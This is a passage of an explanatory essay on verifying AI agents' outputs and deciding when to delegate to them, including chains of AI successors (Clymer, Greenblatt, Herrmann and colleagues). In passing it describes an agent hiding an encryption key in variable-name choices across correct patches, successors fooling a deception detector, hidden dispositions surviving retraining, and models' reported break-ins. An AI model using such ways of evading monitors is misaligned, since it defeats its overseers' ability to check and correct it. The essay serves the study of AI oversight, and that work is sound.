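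*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows how to guarantee that no faulty reasoning is accepted, under the strong assumption that a finite list of candidate verifiers includes a perfect one. The method discards every candidate that disagrees with the training examples, and accepts a piece of reasoning only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier never disagrees with a correct example, so it stays on the list and blocks all faulty reasoning. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the list, and the guarantee disappears if no candidate is perfect.

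A good verifier can also make a weak agent much more capable. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies agents that build a solution step by step while a learned verifier checks each step. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right half the time. Without a verifier, it gets the full solution right about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier lets it try each step up to ten times, it succeeds about 98% of the time. But if the verifier also passes 5% of wrong steps, the success rate falls to about 37%, because a single bad step spoils the solution. *Verify to Amplify* also allows for verifier mistakes that change what the agent proposes next.

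A human verifier will make mistakes too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most work on verifying models' outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker is always right. An earlier paper on the same idea had also assumed that the rounds of checking were independent. If the engineer has an even chance of spotting a flaw each time she reads a patch, and her readings are independent, she will miss it in all ten of ten readings about once in a thousand times. But if she misses it because she doesn't know the rule for leap years, she will miss it on every reading.

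### What the company would still not know about B

A perfect checker would let the company benefit from B without certifying it. The company could let B try each bug first and use A's patch whenever the checker rejects B's. Every patch it installs is then either correct or the one A would have supplied, so the combination fixes at least as many bugs as A alone. This doesn't show that B is better than A, because even if B failed on every bug, the combination would still fix the same bugs as A, though somewhat more slowly.

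With an imperfect checker, the company does need to know how good B is. Suppose its tests pass every good patch and a quarter of the bad ones. If B fixes 60% of bugs, about 14% of the patches that pass are bad. If B fixes only 10%, perhaps because the work has changed, 69% of them are bad, even with the same tests. If a checker passed only one bad output in a million, then even at B's 10% success rate, only about nine in a million of the outputs that pass would be bad. Freivalds' check can easily be that reliable, but no test suite for a billing program is close to that reliable.

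Checking also has to keep up with production. If B writes 1,000 patches a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, the company needs about 42 engineers reviewing patches eight hours a day. It could review a random sample instead, but then most patches would go into use unchecked and the company would again be relying on an estimate of B's average quality.

### Actions that can't wait and harms that add up

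A patch can wait for approval, but many of an agent's outputs are actions. If B is handling an outage, it may have to restart a server within seconds. If it sends a customer's data to the wrong address, no later check can undo the disclosure. Anthropic's review of transcripts found its models' break-ins only after they had happened.

The company can make some actions reversible by keeping backups or having B work on a copy of the system. It would have to check the other actions before B takes them. That means predicting what each action will do in a live system, which is often harder than checking whether a finished patch works.

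Several outputs can also cause harm together even if each one passes its check. Suppose one of B's patches adds a test mode that skips the password, which is safe because customers can't switch it on. A later patch lets customers change more of their settings, including that one. A reviewer who reads only the new lines might reasonably approve both. She could catch the problem by checking the whole program after every change, but that takes much more work, and she would have to look for interactions nobody had described to her.

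Some joint effects don't show up in the program's behaviour. B could choose between two equally good variable names in each of 128 patches, and so reveal a 128-bit encryption key to anyone who knew the encoding and could read the patches. Every patch would be correct, so checking each one for correctness would not reveal the leak. The company could limit such leaks by having another program rename the variables, but B could encode the key in the order of the lines instead.

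And if the company asks B to build its successor, C, checking that output means judging an agent after all.

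## Trusting a successor with every decision, and with building the next one

A company doesn't need to be certain about B to use it. People hand decisions to doctors and financial advisers whom they can't fully evaluate and whose interests differ somewhat from their own. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat handing decisions to an AI system as the same kind of gamble. The company should delegate if it expects better results from the agent's choices than from its own, even though it is unsure what the agent believes and wants.

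### Willingness to delegate any decision

Suppose first that B wants exactly what the company wants, and that they differ only in their beliefs. Let $X$ be an uncertain payoff, $E_B(X)$ the amount B expects it to be, and $E$ the company's own expectation. The company totally trusts B if, for every $X$ and every amount $t$,

$$E[X \mid E_B(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

Herrmann and colleagues start from a theorem that Kevin Dorst and others proved in 2021. Under it, the company should be willing to delegate every possible decision to B if and only if it totally trusts B. Total trust means that, for any quantity, if the company learned that B's expected value was at least $t$, its own expected value would be at least $t$ too.

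Anything less than total trust isn't enough. Suppose, for example, that B gives each proposed change to the billing program either a 90% or a 20% chance of working, and that a change that works is worth $1,000. B values each change it rates at 90% at $900. The company thinks B is overconfident and that only 80% of those changes will work, so it values them at $800 each. If installing a change costs $850, B will install every change it rates at 90%, and the company will expect to lose $50 each time. Whenever total trust fails, there is some price like this at which the company would rather decide for itself.

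But if installation costs $500, the company should still let B decide. B will install the promising changes, for an expected gain of $300 each, and skip the rest. Its overconfidence about the promising changes does harm only when installation costs between $800 and $900, which may never happen.

When B may also want different things, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the requirement becomes much stricter. The company should be willing to delegate everything only if, whenever it would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what B believes and wants, B has the same preference. The proof assumes that B knows its own beliefs and aims, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough. Roughly, this is because any disagreement can be turned into a decision. If the company would prefer patch $a$ and B prefers patch $b$, somebody could ask B to choose between them, and the company would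 lose by having delegated the choice.

Herrmann and colleagues call this near-perfect alignment. B can still know things that the company doesn't, because the theorem compares their preferences after the company has learned B's beliefs. But B's priorities can't differ even slightly from the company's.

Like the worst-case theorems about gates, this theorem covers decisions that may never arise, so it isn't a reason to keep B from working on bugs. It matters more for whether to let B build its successor, because B's choices would then shape every decision C makes, and perhaps D's as well. The theorem also assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which real AI systems don't reliably do. Herrmann and colleagues argue that if delegation is this demanding with such orderly agents, it can only be harder with opaque ones. That seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

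### A bet on the rain

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Somebody will offer her a bet that costs $x$ dollars and pays one dollar if it rains, but she doesn't know $x$ yet. She can let an adviser who shares her aims decide for her. He will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks he is far too cautious, and is certain that it will rain if he says 60% and stay dry if he says 40%.

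The adviser accepts the bet if his probability of rain is higher than the price. Her expected winnings, in dollars, are:

| Price of the bet | She decides alone | The adviser decides | She asks him, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

She never does worse by delegating to him than by deciding alone, whatever the price of the bet. They still disagree about some bets. If the price is 90 cents and he says 60%, she would want to accept and he would refuse. Delegating is no worse here, because she would also have refused without him.

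Herrmann and colleagues compare only two cases, one where she decides alone and one where he decides for her. The last column shows that she does at least as well by asking for his estimate and then deciding herself. Similarly, the engineer could ask B how confident it is in each patch, correct for B's usual overconfidence, and decide what to install. She can do this only if she has a record of B's past estimates and time to use it.

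### Better information, different aims and new decisions

In another of their examples, Alice can choose whether to open a box that is equally likely to contain −$5, $3 or $8. If she decides alone, she opens it and expects to gain $2. Bob can see one of the two amounts that *aren't* in the box. If he had the same aims as Alice, letting him decide would raise her expected gain to $2.33.

But Bob's aims differ from hers in a way she can't predict. Half the time he likes opening boxes, as if each opening were worth an extra $4 to him, and half the time he dislikes it, as if it cost him $3. Her expected gain from delegating is then about $1.92. His information is worth 33 cents to her and his different aims cost her 42, so she should decide for herself, but only just. (Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also counts missed gains as losses, and it gives the same verdict.)

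A more capable agent may also face different decisions than its principal would have. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of acts available to an agent its reach. Suppose Alice can open three boxes, and makes an average of 67 cents per box by opening only those worth opening. Bob has the same beliefs and aims but can also open two better boxes, so he averages $1.90 per box. Alice would gain from delegating to Bob even if he charged her a dollar per box.

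Greater reach can also make things worse by putting B in situations that A never faced. If A could only propose patches but B can log in to the live servers, B will have to decide whether to restart them during an outage, and attackers will have more reason to send it misleading bug reports. The company might trust B's judgement in each situation and still prefer that B never got into it. A paired test wouldn't reveal this problem, because it gives both agents the same bugs.

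The company could instead try to learn from experience by delegating some decisions, keeping others and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues report that this approach settled on the best policy in preliminary simulations, but that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It works well enough for display bugs, but a company might not get a second attempt at choosing an agent that builds all its later agents.

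### A chain of successors

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer has proposed a way to hand over even that job. People would build agents only somewhat more capable than themselves, rather than try to build and check a vastly superhuman system. Those agents would build and vet slightly more capable ones, which would do the same in turn.

Clymer sets two conditions for handing over to AI agents. First, the agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires. He expects this to be fairly easy to check, because developers can work alongside the agents for months. Developers could also remove a year of safety research from the agents' training data and see whether the agents rediscover its results. Second, the agents must be trustworthy, which he expects to be harder to establish. This means that they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will stay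 that way until the job is finished.

Both conditions compare the agents with human overseers, who can also make mistakes, leak secrets or tamper with training data. So a handover could meet both and still be very dangerous, if continued human oversight would be at least as dangerous.

By that time human oversight may be a formality anyway. Clymer imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, far more than people could review, so people might approve much of the work without reading it.

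His argument for taking small steps is:

1. An agent that behaves safely in tests will probably behave safely on similar tasks, unless it is only pretending to be aligned or somebody has tampered with it.
2. Years of research on building safer successors are very unlike any test that people could run beforehand.
3. So the agents should begin with work close to what people have tested, and build harder tests before they move on to harder work.
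4. If each generation checks its work and its successors as well as people would have done, and passes this ability on, the same will be true of every later generation.

Clymer imagined an agent that can faithfully do an expert's work for three months. It creates and checks one that can do six months' work, which creates one that can do a year's, and so on. Eight doublings would produce an agent that could do 64 years' work.

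One critic replied that ten agents with three months each can't always do what one agent could do in six, because some work has to happen in order. The critic added that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe as a whole. Clymer agreed that his illustration was an inefficient way to build anything, and said he meant it to show how trust could last through several handovers.

Another critic questioned the first step. A kind and well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy might do great harm, even if his kindness was real. An honest agent could likewise fail at a new kind of work because it lacks a skill that its earlier work never required. Small steps make such failures less likely, but the previous generation still has to recognise them when they happen.

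Clymer's follow-up, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, responds to a "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection from Yudkowsky and Wentworth. Developers want help with alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so agents trained to produce research the developers approve of may learn to repeat the developers' mistakes. Clymer proposes training agents to imitate how good researchers improve their opinions over time, and checking whether the agents respond sensibly to new evidence. This is a better target than agreement with current opinions, but the developers would still be judging the agents' reasoning in a field where they can't reliably tell good reasoning from bad.

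### Fifty handovers

If each handover independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ succeed with probability $p^n$, so the risk of at least one failure grows with the length of the chain. At 99% reliability per handover, Clymer's eight doublings would all succeed about 92% of the time, but fifty handovers would all succeed about 61% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, all fifty would succeed about 95% of the time.

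Nobody could measure a reliability of 99.9% by watching handovers. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 handovers without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Any figure that high would have to come from an argument about the method.

Making the steps smaller lowers the risk of each one but requires more of them, so it greatly reduces the total risk only if the risk of a step shrinks faster than its size. Suppose one big leap would fail half the time. If risk is proportional to the size of a step, ten equal steps have a 5% risk each, and the chance of at least one failure is still 40%. If risk is proportional to the *square* of the size, each step has a risk of 0.5%, and that chance is only about 5%.

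Clymer's claim that safe behaviour carries over to similar tasks gives some reason to expect that smaller steps between agents carry less risk, though nobody has measured this for successive generations of agents. Some risks may not shrink with the size of the step. If every newly trained successor has a 1% chance of learning to deceive its makers, however small the step, then dividing the same progress into more steps raises the chance that at least one successor will learn to do so.

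### Correcting errors along the way

The product $p^n$ assumes that one failure ruins everything after it. Clymer hopes that the process is more like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after each small push. Agents might notice that a successor's judgement had worsened and repair it before building the next one.

A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose each handover damages a sound agent with probability 1%, and a damaged agent has a 20% chance of being succeeded by a repaired one. After many generations, the probability that the current agent is sound settles at

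$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.01} \approx 95\%$$

It is already very close to that after fifty handovers, compared with 61% if nothing is ever repaired.

However, the model assumes that a damaged agent can still recognise the damage and wants to fix it. That might be true of an agent that has become careless, but one that has acquired different aims might protect them. Hidden dispositions can survive testing and retraining. If one fault in ten is permanent for this reason, the probability after fifty handovers is about 91%, and it keeps falling as the chain gets longer. Even honest agents can miss a decline if they rely on a score that rises while true quality falls.

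Repair also requires the checking agents to have different weaknesses, because copies of one agent may all miss the same fault. Clymer worries that a persuasive but harmful idea could spread through identical agents, when a human overseer might have noticed something was wrong. He therefore requires that the agents be no more likely to fail together than a human and an agent.

Correlation between handovers can make the whole chain more likely to succeed. If the method of building successors either always works or never works, and there is a 99% chance that it works, then fifty handovers all succeed with probability 99%, compared with 61% if each had an independent 99% chance. But if the method doesn't work, every generation will have the same fault, and none is likely to notice it.

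It is also unclear what developers should do when they find a successor reasoning about how to deceive them, since retraining it may only hide the problem. A participant in the discussion of Clymer's proposal suggested using the detector only to reject a successor, then training a new one by a different method, so that training never directly rewards an agent for escaping the detector. Others answered that developers who tried enough methods could select one whose agents fool the detector, much as a learner can overfit a validation set through repeated use. The suggestion seems like a clear improvement, though it protects less with each attempt.

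### Greenblatt's basin

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes in detail what the first agents in such a chain would need to be like. He mainly considers full deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside threats and make the strategic decisions. People would no longer have safeguards that could contain these systems if they turned out to be seriously misaligned.

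Greenblatt hopes that there is a "Basin of Good Deference". An agent is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so, and to avoid a catastrophe in the meantime. The first agents then don't have to be perfect. They should also accept correction and shutdown by the people in charge, and pass this on to their successors. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach.

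Staying in the region would take continual effort. If keeping successors trustworthy took ten times as much work as making them more capable, the agents would need a long lead over less careful competitors, or a way to slow those competitors down. Greenblatt still guesses that agents with a good start and a lead of about a month would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. This is a personal estimate, not the result of a model or an experiment, and it depends heavily on what counts as a good start.

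He would hand over to agents only slightly more capable than the minimum needed for the job. Less capable agents are easier to oversee and less likely to be plotting against their makers. They would also be fast enough, because the months people spend preparing for the handover would be the slow part. He suggests aiming for agents that match top human experts in safety research and judgement. Such experts disagree widely about AI risk, but he thinks agents with the judgement of any of several well-regarded ones would probably be good enough.

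Greenblatt would test the agents in fields where people already know the answers. For example, developers could remove much of string theory from the training data, let the agents work on the subject for a long time, and compare their results with what physicists found. Developers could also check whether the agents reproduce unpublished research, or set traps in which an agent could easily get a high score by doing something it shouldn't.

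None of this directly tests agents on work that people can't check, so he would also measure how behaviour changes as checking gets worse. Developers could train some agents with careful supervision of long tasks and others with poor supervision of short ones, then test them all on tasks whose answers are known. If the poorly supervised agents behaved almost as well, that would be some evidence that good behaviour extends beyond what people can supervise. If they behaved much worse, the developers would expect similar trouble on tasks they can't check.

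Long trials are also possible, because the agents would work quickly. If they worked at fifty times human speed and had six months after the handover, a trial lasting a fifth of that time would cover five years of work at a human pace. Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is that people might need years to judge the result. He doesn't think messy conceptual reasoning is much easier to check than to produce.

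Greenblatt's whole account for Redwood Research rests on the explicit assumption that somebody has separately dealt with scheming, in which an agent pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. He makes the same assumption about tampered training data and about agents that behave differently because they know they are being tested. Released models already recognise many of their tests. This is a sensible way to divide up the research, but his tests couldn't justify a handover unless these other problems were solved, and he says that scheming is a large part of the difficulty.

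Greenblatt also does not expect his tests to give a high level of assurance. He would hand over when his best guess was that doing so was better than the alternatives. That could mean accepting an extreme risk if time was short, though he would much prefer to have more time.

### Keeping the decision after giving up the judgement

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. If the woman with the rain bet asks for the adviser's estimate, believes it and then places the bet herself, she hands over trust but keeps the decision. An engineer who has to approve each of B's patches also keeps the decision, but if she can no longer judge the patches, she has given B her trust, whether or not she meant to.

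Keeping the decision is still useful. She can stop approving patches when customers start to complain, and B has to persuade her before it can act, which leaves a record. But her approval protects the company only against problems that she or someone else can notice in time. If B recommends C as its successor and nobody else can assess C, her approval adds very little to B's recommendation.

How much she has to trust B also depends on the work. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating research by its output and evaluating it by the process that produced it. If B claims that a new training method makes agents more honest on a given test, she can rerun the experiment without trusting B. If B argues that the method will still work on agents far more capable than any that exist, she may have no experiment to run and no agreed standard for judging the argument. She would then have to judge B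 itself, based on what she knows about it.

This is a reason to delegate the checkable research first. Greenblatt's partial deference is similar, in that agents take over some tasks while people keep those they don't yet trust the agents to do. Both approaches postpone the step that requires the most trust, though competition may limit how long a company can wait.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further and proposes that developers aim for conditions under which delegation is acceptable, rather than for verified alignment. Herrmann and colleagues similarly recommend working out when an agent's combination of aims, accuracy and reach is good enough for a particular context. This approach appeals to the company because it can check some of the conditions without knowing what B wants. For example, it can confirm that backups exist, that B can't reach the customer database, and that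 an engineer can put A back within an hour.

Conditions like these could justify letting B fix bugs even if the company has serious doubts about B's aims. They are harder to maintain when B builds C, because C may be able to do things the company didn't anticipate when it set its restrictions. If C also manages the backups and decides when to replace an agent, the company's ability to undo its choice depends on C.
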